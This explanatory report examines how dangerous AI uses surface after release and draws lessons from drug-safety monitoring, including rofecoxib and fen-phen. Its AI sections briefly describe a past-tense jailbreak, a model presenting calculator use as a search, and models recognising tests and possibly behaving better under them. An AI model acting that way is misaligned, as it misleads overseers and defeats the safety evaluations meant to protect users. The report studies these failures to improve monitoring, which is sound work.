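# Finding dangerous uses of AI after release: what monitoring can catch and how quickly

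## Why are some dangerous uses of AI found only after release?

General-purpose AI models, like those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are programs that learn patterns from very large amounts of data and can then do many kinds of task, such as writing text, producing images or operating a computer. The companies that build them test each new model before releasing it to the public, but they discover some dangerous uses and effects only after release, from their own records, outside researchers or the people harmed.

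A danger can also be found at a release gate, a check that a product such as a medicine or an aircraft must pass before the public may use it. Such a check is easiest to design when the product has a stated purpose. A trial of a blood-pressure tablet recruits people with high blood pressure, gives them the dose that the label will recommend and counts the outcomes. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) explains that safety standards for other products start in the same way. The maker writes down the intended use, adds the misuse that it can reasonably foresee, and judges the risk against that description. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. This figure is usable because everyone agrees on what an airliner is for and airlines can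 count flight hours.

Users decide what to do with a general-purpose model, and they keep finding new uses for it after release. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) sorted messages into 53 kinds of task and found that, six months after signing up, users had tried twice as many kinds as in their first four weeks. The count is cumulative, so it could only rise, but a doubling still makes users' first month a poor guide to what they will have tried by the sixth. Nearly all of these uses are harmless, and the dangerous ones are a small part of those that the developer neither planned nor approved. Ziosi and colleagues judge that methods for anticipating misuse of these models remain immature, and that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems.

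AI companies check for some dangers before release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review written by more than 100 independent experts, notes that in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because, after testing, they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. But testers could check for this danger only because someone had already thought of it.

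### Testers look for what they can imagine

One common check is red-teaming, in which a group plays the attacker and searches for ways to make the model misbehave. The result depends on who is on the team, what instructions they have, how many rounds of attack they run and which tools the model can use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* therefore warns against treating a clean result as proof of low risk. In one of its examples of a missed weakness, researchers got past the safety training of some models simply by putting a harmful request into the past tense.

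OpenAI has tried to rely less on the tester's imagination. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a method in which the company takes recent conversations between users and an older model, deletes the older model's last reply and has the unreleased model write a new one. A program then searches the new replies for bad behaviour, including kinds that nobody was tracking. The full paper, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, compares this method with OpenAI's usual tests, which consist of prompts that had caused trouble before. It covers 13 cases in which the rate of some bad behaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 after a new model came out. Replaying ordinary conversations predicted the direction of the change in 12 cases, while the usual tests predicted it in 7, which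 is about what chance would give.

The same replay, run in retrospect, found a behavior in GPT-5.1 that OpenAI came to call "calculator hacking", in which the model used its web browser as a calculator while presenting the step as a search. The fault is minor, but it is a fair example of one that no one would have written a test for. Because the method replays what people asked of the last model, it misses uses that become possible only with the new one, or that occur to somebody only after a new tool appears.

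### Rare events need more use than any test provides

Even a tester who thinks of the right danger may not run enough trials to see it. Under the statistical rule of three, if *n* trials show no event, the true rate may still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence.

Let *p* be the chance of the event in one trial. The chance that *n* independent trials all pass without it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest *p* that is still plausible after such a result is the one that makes this chance 5%, so (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

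Drug researchers have used the rule for decades; *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* traces its first discussion in the medical literature to 1975. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples above 30 and adds that "zero events detected" never shows that a treatment is free of the suspected effect. For example, *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* describes a study of an inhaled painkiller in which the true rate of liver problems could be 1 in 417 even if none appeared among 1,250 patients. The researchers expected about 16 liver problems in a group of that size, so they planned a comparison group to help tell whether the drug was responsible. Because the cause can be unclear, a harm that follows use of a product is called an adverse event, whether or not the product caused it.

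The same arithmetic is worrying for AI because AI is used so much. The illustrative numbers below are for a hypothetical model that handles 100 million conversations a day.

| Test conversations, all clean | Highest rate still plausible | Events per day at that rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 1 in 333 | 300,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 3,333 | 30,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 333,333 | 300 |
| 300,000,000 | 1 in 100,000,000 | 1 |

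A developer with 10,000 clean test conversations cannot rule out 30,000 harmful events a day. To rule out more than one a day, it would need 300 million clean conversations, which is three days of public use. The daily volume in the table is plausible. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, put typical test sets at hundreds to thousands of queries and the daily load of deployed models at billions. ChatGPT alone had close to a billion weekly users by the middle of 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late* (2026).

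The rule gives an upper limit, and the true rate may be far lower, or zero. The limit holds only if the test conversations are a fair sample of real ones and the testers recognise harmful answers. Red-teamers deliberately test many hard cases, so their sample doesn't represent ordinary use. This helps them find rare failures sooner, but when they find none, they can't use that result to estimate the failure rate in ordinary use.

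Developers can forecast rare failures to some extent before they happen. Jones and colleagues observe that a prompt which a model nearly always refuses will occasionally succeed if someone sends it often enough. They estimate that small probability for each test prompt. They then take the ten riskiest prompts, fit a line to how the risk rises as the sample grows, and extend the line to samples too large to test. In their experiments on dangerous chemical and biological instructions, forecasts for 90,000 queries made from 900 came within a factor of ten of the true risk in 86% of cases. That is accurate enough to show a developer where to worry, but not to certify that a model is safe. The method also assumes that future queries will resemble the test queries, and an inventive user's queries will not.

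OpenAI's replay method also has trouble detecting rare failures, though its detection limit is different. It drew on about 1.3 million conversations from four successive models, and its forecasts were typically off by a factor of 1.5. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 concerned calculator hacking again. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the released model produced 35.2, mainly because the replay did not reproduce the real product closely enough. OpenAI does not expect the method to measure anything rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a run of one million, yet at the volume assumed in the table it would happen ten times a day. Discovering such failures only after release may be tolerable if the harm is minor and reversible, but it is the main argument for a gate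 if a single failure could be catastrophic.

### Some harm never shows in a single conversation

A test usually examines a model's answer, but whether that answer does damage can depend on who reads it, what they do next and what other software they connect to the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a medical study in which models with strong test scores still gave unsafe or ambiguous replies across more than 300,000 real interactions. It also describes an experiment in which researchers trained models to sound warm. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing a conspiracy theory or giving unsafe medical advice, while their scores on standard tests stayed about the same.

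Connecting a model to other software changes what it can do. A model that can only write needs different tests from the same model with a browser, a payment account and permission to run code, and the developer may never see that combination before a customer builds it. Users can also split a forbidden request into small steps that each look innocent. Some harms appear only across many uses. If many employers screen job applications with the same few AI systems, a slight bias in one system can shut the same people out at every employer that uses it, even if no individual conversation looks wrong.

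Models are increasingly able to distinguish tests from real use. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether records came from tests or real use, it labelled at least 99% of the records from conventional tests as tests, compared with about 5% of real conversations. A model that behaves better when it detects a test can pass a pre-release test that it should fail. Replayed conversations largely avoid this problem, since GPT-5.2 labelled them as tests no more often than it did real conversations.

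### What becomes visible once people use a model

Releasing an AI system produces evidence that no test could, but it is spread among different parties. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) sorts this evidence into three kinds, and Ziosi and colleagues still used the same division in 2026.

Model integration and usage information covers where a model is running and how much it is used, such as the number of users or the volume of requests from hospitals or banks. The companies that host the model usually hold this information. It is needed to measure exposure, the amount of use by which a count of harms is divided to give a rate. Fifty reports of harm would be one for every 20 users if the model had a thousand users, but one for every two million if it had a hundred million.

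Application usage information covers what people do with a particular product built on the model, and the product's developer normally has the logs. It could reveal that customers are using a writing assistant as a therapist. Impact and incident information covers what happened in the world afterwards, and it comes mostly from outside observation, such as surveys, news reports or complaints. An incident here is an event in which an AI system caused, or nearly caused, harm; laws define "serious" or "critical" incidents more narrowly.

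Stein and colleagues argue for combining the three kinds of information, because it takes complaints to identify a harm and usage data to calculate its rate. They want governments to do this, since companies have little reason to publish what they hold. But users expect privacy, and competitors could learn from usage figures where a company's customers are. Requiring companies to report misuse statistics might even reward those that detect less. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters and run it on their own machine, so there may be no central record of its use.

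### The chain from release to the end of harm

How quickly discovery works depends on a chain of events:

release → first harm → first report → signal → confirmation → action → end of harm

A report is somebody's account of a harm or a flaw. A signal is enough evidence of a possible new danger to justify investigating it. One alarming report may be enough, or it may take several hundred weak ones. Confirmation means establishing that the danger is real and that the product contributes to it. Action is a measure that reduces the harm, such as blocking a type of request or closing accounts. The harm may continue after the action, most obviously with an open-weight model, because its developer cannot recall the copies.

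The total delay is the sum of the delays at each step, and a system can be fast at one step and slow at the next. Suppose the first report arrives 5 days after the first harm, the signal 1 day later, confirmation after another 14 days and action after a further 60, and the harm takes 20 more days to die out, for a total of 100 days. The time to signal, counted from the first harm, is only 6 days, but the time from signal to action is 74. Better detection software could save at most a day between report and signal, whereas halving the wait between confirmation and action would save 30. Time to signal can also be counted from release, which includes the period before anyone thought of the dangerous use, so two figures are comparable only if they start from the same event.

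Four systems for finding dangers enter this chain at different points. Drug safety monitoring gathers reports of adverse events from doctors, patients and manufacturers, and compares them with what one would expect without the drug. It has a long record of measured delays that AI monitoring can draw on. Incident databases collect published accounts of harm from AI, and reporting duties require companies to tell an authority about certain incidents. Both normally begin after something has gone wrong. A bug bounty, a standing offer to pay outsiders who report flaws within stated rules, can reveal a danger before it causes harm. Usage monitoring is a company's own analysis of the conversations and actions passing through its models. It uses classifiers, which are programs that label requests as harmful or harmless, and tools such as Anthropic's Clio, which groups conversations by theme. It can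 detect a dangerous use before anybody complains, if that use runs through the company's own computers.

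## How are harms from approved drugs discovered, and how long does it take?

Before a new medicine can be sold in the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews its clinical trials and decides whether the benefits outweigh the harms. After approval, regulators look for harms that the trials were too small to show. They check reports of suspected reactions for patterns, and they search the medical records of large populations for illnesses that are unusually common among the drug's users.

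### Searching reports for a pattern

A spontaneous report is an account of a suspected drug reaction that a doctor, patient or manufacturer submits outside any study. A doctor might see a patient with liver failure, notice that she began a new tablet six weeks earlier, and write to the regulator. One such report proves little, since the patient might have fallen ill anyway, but regulators and companies have often acted without stronger evidence. *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2016) examined products withdrawn between 1953 and 2013. For 71% of them, the best evidence available before withdrawal was case reports, which describe what happened to one patient or a few. The share fell from 85% for products launched in the 1950s to 35% for those launched between 2000 and 2008, though the last group contains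 only 26 products.

The FDA used to process about 6 million reports a year on all the products it regulates. With so many, its staff need a way to find drugs for which an unusually large share of reports concern one illness. In *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation*, Evans, Waller and Davis (2001) developed a simple measure of this, using the database of Britain's reporting system, the Yellow Card scheme. The measure needs only four counts. The counts in the example below are invented.

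| | Heart-attack reports | Reports of anything else | All reports |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The drug in question | *a* = 30 | *b* = 970 | 1,000 |
| All other drugs | *c* = 1,000 | *d* = 99,000 | 100,000 |

The proportional reporting ratio is the heart-attack share for the drug divided by the heart-attack share for all the others:

PRR = [*a*/(*a* + *b*)] / [*c*/(*c* + *d*)] = (30/1,000) / (1,000/100,000) = 0.03/0.01 = 3

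A high ratio can arise by chance when the counts are small. Evans and colleagues therefore required at least three reports, a PRR of at least 2 and a chi-squared value of at least 4 before they called something a signal. Chi-squared measures how far the counts are from what we would expect if the drug and the illness were unrelated. In the example, the drug has 30 heart-attack reports instead of the expected 10 or so, and chi-squared is about 39, so the drug easily meets all three criteria.

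The team tried the method on 15 newly marketed drugs that had attracted many reports. Between 1996 and 1998, 481 combinations of a drug and a reaction met all three conditions. Doctors already knew of 70% of these reactions, and another 13% probably came from the disease the drug was treating. The remaining 17%, or about 82 combinations, needed investigation. The high share of known reactions is encouraging because it means the method picks up real ones, but it also means that people have to sort through several combinations to find each new lead.

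A PRR of 3 does not mean that the drug triples the risk of a heart attack, because the reports do not show how many people took the drug and so cannot give a rate. The PRR also compares reports only with other reports, so it can change when the number of heart attacks has not. Suppose a newspaper writes that the drug causes nausea, and 2,000 patients then report nausea. The drug now has 3,000 reports, the 30 heart attacks make up 1% of them, and the PRR drops from 3 to 1. The signal disappears although just as many people are having heart attacks. The editorial *Pharmacoepidemiology in chronic diseases* says such an estimate "reflects the reporting process as much as the drug itself" and recommends repeating the analysis in another country's database, where reporting habits may differ.

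### Most reactions go unreported

*Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) gives the best general estimate of how many drug reactions reporting systems miss. It reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries in which researchers had searched intensively for drug reactions and then checked how many had reached the official system. In the median study, 94% had not, and the middle half of the estimates ran from 82% to 98%. Doctors reported serious harm somewhat more often, but across 19 studies of specific severe reactions, a median of 85% still went unreported. If 94% of reactions go unreported, it takes about 50 of them to produce the three reports that Evans and colleagues asked for, compared with 20 if 85% go unreported.

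Reporting rates vary widely around these medians. The review *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening reaction in which the skin detaches. Of 674 episodes over six years, only 4% were reported to the national monitoring programme. At one Australian centre, however, staff had reported 71.6% of 81 severe skin reactions. *Empirical estimation of under-reporting* (Alatawi and Hansen, 2017) compared reports to the FDA with the number of reactions expected from each drug's use. For statins, which lower cholesterol, the share reported ranged from about 0.01% to 44%, depending on the reaction. For some biological drugs, the FDA had more reports than the expected number of cases.

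This unevenness distorts the PRR more than the low average does, because the ratio is wrong when reporting rates differ between drugs or illnesses. If people reported exactly 6% of the cases of every reaction to every drug, all four counts would shrink by the same factor and the ratio would not change. The signal would come later, because the counts would take longer to build up, but it would point in the right direction.

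Publicity is one cause of such differences. In *Estimating the extent of reporting to FDA* (2008), McAdams, Staffa and Dal Pan studied rhabdomyolysis, a severe breakdown of muscle that statins occasionally cause. They estimated that the FDA received reports of 14.8% of hospitalised cases among users of one statin, cerivastatin, before a warning letter went out to doctors, and 35.0% afterwards. Anyone who used the number of reports to measure how often the reaction occurred would have thought that the drug had become more than twice as dangerous. The researchers estimated that 5% to 15% of cases are reported without publicity, which roughly agrees with Hazell and Shakir's figure for severe reactions.

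On March 11, 2026, the US FDA launched the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS), which replaces the drug database FAERS and combines reports previously spread over seven databases. The agency now publishes reports in real time instead of quarterly, which can let independent researchers detect a signal up to three months sooner. The new system does little about harms that go unreported. The law firm Morgan Lewis notes in *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026) that the launch does not change the FDA's requirements for submitting reports.

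### Counting harms in medical records

Health insurers and hospital networks record who received a drug and who later fell ill, so an investigator with access to both sets of records knows how many people were exposed. These records are kept even if nobody suspects the drug or fills in a form, and they include prescriptions for uses the regulator never approved.

The investigator first picks a drug and a possible harm, and works out how many cases to expect if the drug is harmless. *Active Surveillance for COVID-19 Vaccine Safety Using Sequential Analysis in Korea* describes the calculation for vaccines. The researchers multiplied the number of days vaccinated people had spent in the risk period by the background rate of the illness. They lowered the result to allow for cases that had occurred but had not yet reached the database. Without this correction, a vaccine would always look safer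 in the most recent months. Each month they compared total cases with the expected number.

Repeated checking raises the chance of a false alarm. If a test has a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, running it twelve times on independent data gives a 46% chance of at least one. Monthly checks of a growing database reuse earlier data, so the true figure is lower, but it is still well above 5%. Sequential testing corrects for this by setting a stricter threshold in advance.

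A common version is the maximised sequential probability ratio test, or maxSPRT, which measures how much better the data fit a raised risk than an unchanged one. Let *E* be the expected number of cases and *O* the observed number. If the drug multiplies the risk by *r*, and cases follow the usual Poisson distribution for counts, the probability of seeing *O* cases is proportional to (*rE*)ᴼ e⁻ʳᴱ. The value of *r* that fits best is *O*/*E*. Dividing the probability at that value by the probability at *r* = 1, and taking the logarithm, gives the log-likelihood ratio:

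LLR = *O* ln(*O*/*E*) − (*O* − *E*)

If *O* is no larger than *E*, the LLR is set to zero, because the test is only for increases. Before monitoring starts, the investigators calculate a critical value from the number of looks they plan, the amount of data they expect and the chance of a false alarm they will accept. Under the stopping rule in *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance*, a signal occurs the first time the LLR exceeds the critical value.

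For example, a drug's users might normally have 2 heart attacks per 1,000 patient-years, and the critical value for the log-likelihood ratio (LLR) might be 3.8. After 10,000 patient-years, the expected number of heart attacks is 20. If there have been 30, the LLR is 30 ln 1.5 − 10, or about 2.2, which is too low for a signal. After 20,000 patient-years, with 60 heart attacks against an expected 40, the LLR is about 4.3, which is high enough. The drug raised the risk by half throughout, but investigators needed twice the exposure to detect it. A widely used drug's harm will therefore be detected much sooner than that of an equally dangerous drug that is rarely used.

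Brown and colleagues (2007), in *Early detection of adverse drug events within population-based health networks*, tried maxSPRT on old data from nine American health plans. According to the review *Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data*, the plans had about eight million members and the data covered six years. The team tested five pairs of a drug and a harm that doctors already knew to be connected, and two pairs that should have produced no signal. Four of the five known harms produced a signal, between 13 and 39 months after monitoring began, and the other two pairs produced none. Detection took this long even though the data covered millions of people and the team had chosen in advance which harms to look for.

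A strict threshold protects against chance but not against faulty records. *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* describes an early example from the Vaccine Safety Datalink, a US network for monitoring vaccines. The network's developers tested their method on two kinds of whooping-cough vaccine and expected to find more seizures with the older one, but the data showed more with the newer one. Recorded seizures had risen strongly over the years, most likely because the participating sites had become better at collecting data, and this made the newer vaccine look worse. More data of the same kind would have made the wrong result look more certain.

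### From launch to withdrawal

For each of their 462 withdrawn products, Onakpoya and colleagues looked up the year of launch, the year somebody first reported the relevant reaction in the literature, and the year the product was first taken off the market in any country. The brackets show the range of the middle half of values.

| Interval | All 462 products, median years | 286 launched after 1960, median years |
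| --- | --- | --- |
| Launch to first report | 8 (2–20) | 4 (1–10) |
| First report to first withdrawal | 6 (1–15) | 3 (0–8) |
| Launch to first withdrawal | 18 (6–34) | 10 (3–19) |

The first two medians need not add up to the third, because each was calculated separately. The figures for drugs launched after 1960 are the better guide to modern regulation, and even in that group the typical withdrawn drug was on sale for a decade. The study could not determine how much of that decade passed between patients first suffering a reaction and the first published report of it.

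Harms were first reported sooner for newer drugs, but the time from first report to withdrawal did not shorten consistently among drugs launched after 1960. Drugs whose harms were reported quickly were not withdrawn any faster after the report. There was some sign of progress from 1985 onwards, when more than 80% of withdrawals came within five years of the first report, compared with just over half in the whole collection. However, the study's design makes recent drugs look faster. Its list ends in 2013, so a drug launched in 2005 could be included only if it was withdrawn within eight years, while one launched in 1965 had nearly half a century. This bias makes it more striking that the time from report to withdrawal did not consistently improve. Onakpoya and colleagues suggest that much of the delay is explained by inconsistent enforcement and the difficulty of proving that a drug caused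 the harm.

Even when patients die, a drug can stay on sale for years. Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2015), in *Delays in the post-marketing withdrawal of drugs*, examined 95 drugs that regulators or companies had withdrawn at least partly because patients died. Of the 81 launched after 1950, 38% were withdrawn within a year of the first reported death, but 47% stayed on sale for more than two years after it. The delay between first reported death and withdrawal had not improved in 60 years. It averaged 4 years for drugs that killed patients at normal doses and 13 years for those that killed by overdose. The overdose group contains only 12 drugs, but the difference is plausible because a regulator can blame an overdose on how the patient used the drug.

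A withdrawal in one country may also leave patients elsewhere exposed. Of the 462 products, 179 were withdrawn in only one country and 43 were withdrawn worldwide. The first recorded death linked to the painkiller metamizole was in 1952. Norway and Sweden removed the drug in 1974. Sweden allowed it back in 1995 and removed it again in 1999, while other countries kept it on sale with a changed label.

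### Warnings come sooner than withdrawals

Studies of withdrawn drugs cover only the worst cases. Fewer than 2% of the drugs that the FDA approved between 1950 and 2011 were withdrawn. When the agency finds a harm, it usually does something milder, such as adding a warning to the label.

*Postmarket Drug Safety−Related Actions* (Doernberg, Wallach and colleagues, February 2026) followed all 560 new drugs and biological treatments that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2019. The study counted withdrawals for safety reasons, new boxed warnings (the most prominent kind on an American label) and public safety communications as safety actions. By the end of 2024, the agency had acted on 130 of the products, or 23.2%. Among products that drew an action within five years of approval, the median time to the first one fell from 3.1 years to 1.8 after a 2007 law widened the FDA's powers to monitor drugs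 and order further studies.

That comparison leaves out every drug on which the FDA acted later or never. The share of drugs with an action in the first five years also fell, from 20.7% to 14.4%, though the drop narrowly missed statistical significance. When Doernberg and colleagues compared all the drugs and adjusted for differences between them, they found no significant change in the time to first action. They estimated that the time had shrunk to 40% of what it was, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 15% to 107%, so the law may have made a large difference or none.

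The time to first action seems to depend a good deal on the type of drug. Among more recent approvals, it was about eight times as long for drugs with "orphan" status, which treat rare diseases, as for others. Few people take these drugs, so a longer delay is expected if detection depends on exposure. For drugs with "breakthrough" status, which speeds up the development of promising treatments, the time was a tenth as long as for drugs without it. Perhaps faster approval leaves more harms to discover afterwards, although regulators may also watch these drugs more closely.

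The 2007 law requires the FDA to publish a quarterly list of the possible dangers that its staff find in the report database. The agency stresses in *New Safety Information or Potential Signals of Serious Risks* that a drug's appearance on the list means only that an evaluation is under way, not that the drug causes the harm. In *Characterization and corroboration of safety signals*, Dhodapkar and colleagues (2022) looked up what happened to the 603 signals that the FDA listed from 2008 to 2019.

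By December 2021 the FDA had resolved 413 of the signals on this list. It had resolved 93% of those that were at least three years old but only 20% of the newer ones (41 of 204), so an evaluation often takes years. Of the resolved signals, 78% led to regulatory action, nearly always a label change, so a listed signal is usually worth taking seriously. This yield is far better than the 17% that Evans and colleagues got from the statistic alone. FDA staff have already removed known reactions and implausible signals before the list appears.

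It is harder to say whether the FDA was right in each case. Dhodapkar and colleagues found relevant published research on 57 resolved signals from 2014 and 2015, and at least one study supported the FDA's action for only 17 of them. Sentinel, the agency's own programme for checking drug safety in health records, had published relevant assessments of four signals, and none supported what the FDA had done. The FDA may have had evidence that it did not publish. It may also have decided that weak evidence is enough to justify a label warning because a warning has few downsides, which would be reasonable for a warning but much less so for a withdrawal.

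### Rofecoxib: an early signal and a late withdrawal

Merck launched the painkiller rofecoxib (Vioxx) in the United States in May 1999. Merck withdrew it more than five years later, in September 2004, after a randomised trial in patients with colorectal polyps showed that the drug raised the risk of heart attacks and other cardiovascular harm.

Heart attacks are hard to detect as a drug harm when reporting depends on someone suspecting the drug, because they are common and many people who take painkillers for arthritis are old enough to be at risk anyway. Brownstein, Sordo and colleagues (2007), in *The Tell-Tale Heart*, think it very unlikely that a doctor in those years would have connected a heart attack with rofecoxib and reported it. Some people did make the connection. In Australian data, three measures of disproportion, including the PRR, would have raised a signal within one to three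 years of the drug's arrival, and so would a method based on insurance claims.

Brownstein and colleagues asked what hospital admissions alone could have revealed. They compared the monthly rate of heart-attack admissions at two Boston hospitals with a baseline from 1997 and 1998, using a cumulative sum. This method, from factory quality control, adds up each month's deviation from the expected level, so that a small but persistent rise eventually crosses a threshold. The sum first crossed the threshold in January 2000, eight months after the launch, when admissions were 9.3% above the expected level. A second rise began in November 2000 and kept the sum above the threshold for 48 consecutive months, until October 2004, the month after the withdrawal.

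The same study reports that American pharmacies dispensed about 107 million rofecoxib prescriptions between 1999 and 2004. About 102 million of them came after the end of 1999, so an early response could have prevented most of this use.

However, the danger was easier to find because Brownstein and colleagues already knew which illness to plot and roughly when the line should rise. In January 2000 nobody had a particular reason to look at that chart. The researchers set the threshold to give one false alarm every 50 months, so the chance of a false alarm in the 13 months after the baseline was about 23%. A hospital network that followed 100 illnesses this way would get about two false alarms a month. The admissions data also did not show which drugs patients were taking, so they could not separate the effects of rofecoxib from those of celecoxib, a similar painkiller that had come onto the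 market only four months earlier.

The test by Brown and colleagues was more careful, because it included harmless drugs and linked each illness to the people who had taken the drug. It raised no false alarms, but it included only two harmless pairs. By the reasoning behind the rule of three, that result is compatible with a true false-alarm rate as high as 78%.

Live monitoring is better evidence than tests on old data that detection can work without hindsight. The FDA's staff listed 603 signals without knowing which would turn out to be real, and most of the resolved ones led to action. The Vaccine Safety Datalink began live sequential monitoring in 2005, after trials on old data. But hindsight does affect estimates of how early a harm could be found. A well-aimed search could have raised an alarm about rofecoxib at eight months, but a regulator watching thousands of combinations of drugs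 and side effects would probably have needed longer to pick this one out and believe it.

The objection is much weaker after November 2000, when researchers published VIGOR, a large trial that compared rofecoxib with an older painkiller, naproxen, and found more heart attacks among the patients on rofecoxib. Investigators then knew which drug and which harm to look at. But the trial had no placebo group, so they could not tell from it whether rofecoxib was causing heart attacks or naproxen was preventing them. Health records could have helped answer that question because they include people who took neither drug. Merck withdrew rofecoxib 46 months after VIGOR was published, and about 81 million of the 107 million prescriptions date from 2001 or later.

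## What happened when doctors devised dangerous uses of approved drugs?

Rofecoxib was dangerous in its ordinary use as a painkiller. In many countries, once a regulator approves a drug, doctors may also prescribe it for a purpose, dose, patient group or combination that no regulator has approved. This off-label use is medicine's closest parallel to user-originated use of AI, which users devise and the developer neither planned nor approved.

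Off-label use is common and often beneficial. The survey-based study *Prevalence and relationship with health of off-label and contraindicated drug use* found that 25% of prescription uses in the United States were off-label. *Off-label use of medicines in South Africa* (Ngcobo and Mathibe, 2024) gives the example of propranolol, which the FDA approved in 1968 for irregular heartbeat. Heart patients who took it had fewer migraines, and doctors prescribed it for migraine for years before the FDA approved that use in 1979. Many off-label uses are never approved, because getting approval for a new use of an old drug can cost the manufacturer more than it would gain.

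### How two old diet drugs became fen-phen

Fen-phen combined two appetite suppressants, fenfluramine and phentermine. The FDA had approved phentermine in 1959 and fenfluramine in 1973, each for use alone and for only a few weeks. Fenfluramine sold poorly because it made people drowsy and affected their mood. In 1983 Michael Weintraub, a pharmacologist at the University of Rochester, suggested that phentermine, a stimulant, would offset these effects. *Fen Phen Nation* (Cohen, 2003) describes Weintraub's four-year study of 121 people, who lost about 32 pounds on average. Doctors began prescribing the combination after he published the results in 1992, and it reached a mass audience in 1995 through articles in *Allure* and *Reader's Digest*.

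By mid-1996 one chain of clinics in southern California said it had treated more than 30,000 people. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Slim Hopes?* that family doctors and gynaecologists were adding fen-phen programmes to raise their profits, and that women with only 5 or 10 pounds to lose were seeking fen-phen. Weintraub, who by then worked at the FDA, complained that doctors were giving the drugs to the wrong people. He had meant the treatment for patients at least 30% above their ideal weight.

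American prescriptions for the two drugs exceeded 18 million in 1996, but there were far fewer patients because each needed both drugs and repeated prescriptions. That year the FDA also approved dexfenfluramine, a refined version of fenfluramine. A report from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), *Cardiac Valvulopathy Associated with Exposure to Fenfluramine or Dexfenfluramine* (1997), estimated the number of patients from the 14 million prescriptions for fenfluramine or dexfenfluramine since 1995. If each prescription lasted a month and a typical patient took the drug for 3 to 12 months, between 1.2 and 4.7 million people had taken one or the other.

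### Who noticed the heart damage

Pam Ruff, who made ultrasound images of hearts at the MeritCare hospital in Fargo, North Dakota, was the first person known to have suspected fen-phen. In December 1994, according to Prairie Public's *Finding Fen-Phen* (2004), she saw leaking heart valves in two fairly young women and noted that both were taking the drugs. The hospital's cardiologists thought it was probably a coincidence, because nobody had reported such a link. Ruff kept collecting cases, and after two years she had about twenty.

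Doctors at the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota independently found the same damage. *Valvular Heart Disease Associated with Fenfluramine–Phentermine* (Connolly, Crary and colleagues, 1997) reports that in May 1996 a surgeon repairing a 41-year-old woman's heart valve saw that it was glistening white, like valves damaged by ergotamine, a migraine drug she had never taken. Doctors learned in a later consultation that she had taken fen-phen for 25 months. According to The New York Times (1997), one of the clinic's surgeons asked its pharmacy whether anyone had ever reported that the diet drugs caused valve problems, and was told no.

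The two groups made contact in January 1997, when a doctor from Fargo called the Mayo Clinic to ask about diet drugs and heart valves. In April, a Mayo cardiologist working in another city, who still had not heard of the earlier cases, saw a similar patient and asked a colleague the same question. The two centres eventually described 24 women, 19 of them from Fargo. They had not searched any database for cases.

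The *New England Journal of Medicine* released the finding on July 8, 1997, seven weeks before the printed issue. The FDA issued a warning that day and then wrote to 700,000 health professionals and institutions to ask for similar cases. In early September, it received heart scans from five groups of people who had taken fenfluramine or dexfenfluramine. Of these people, 32.8% had leaking valves that met the FDA's definition, compared with an estimated 5% or less of the general population. The manufacturers withdrew both drugs on September 15.

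The public warning about fen-phen came 31 months after Ruff became suspicious, and the withdrawal followed only 69 days later. Going from warning to withdrawal took three years for the typical withdrawn drug launched after 1960. Fen-phen had been in use for five years and widely popular for more than two before the public heard of the danger, so regulators could have prevented little of the harm by acting faster unless they had also learned of the danger sooner.

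The first delay was long partly because the doctors who prescribed the drugs were not the ones who found the damage. A diet clinic could easily miss it, since only 17% of the affected people in the five surveys had a heart murmur that a doctor could hear. Ruff could see the valves themselves, and the damage stood out because it was unusual in women under 50. Her colleagues doubted her because there were no previous reports, which is worrying because a new danger never has any.

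### Could a test have caught it?

The early surveys probably overstated how many users had damaged valves. *Valvular regurgitation and surgery associated with fenfluramine use* (Dahl, Allen and colleagues, 2008) reports leakage of the same degree in 19.6% of women and 11.8% of men among 5,743 former users in Utah. The study had no comparison group of people who had never taken the drugs, but controlled studies published in 1998 had already supported the link. Serious illness was much rarer. Thirty-eight patients (0.66%) had valve surgery, and the drugs were clearly involved in 25 of those cases.

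At the lower of these two rates, about 14 of the 121 volunteers in Weintraub's study would have had a leaking valve, including perhaps six who would have had one without the drug. At the surgery rate, fewer than one would have needed an operation. Scanning every volunteer's heart could therefore have revealed the damage, but waiting for patients to become seriously ill probably would not have. There was some reason to scan, because fenfluramine acts by increasing serotonin, a chemical messenger in the body, and doctors already knew that ergotamine and another drug resembling serotonin could damage heart valves.

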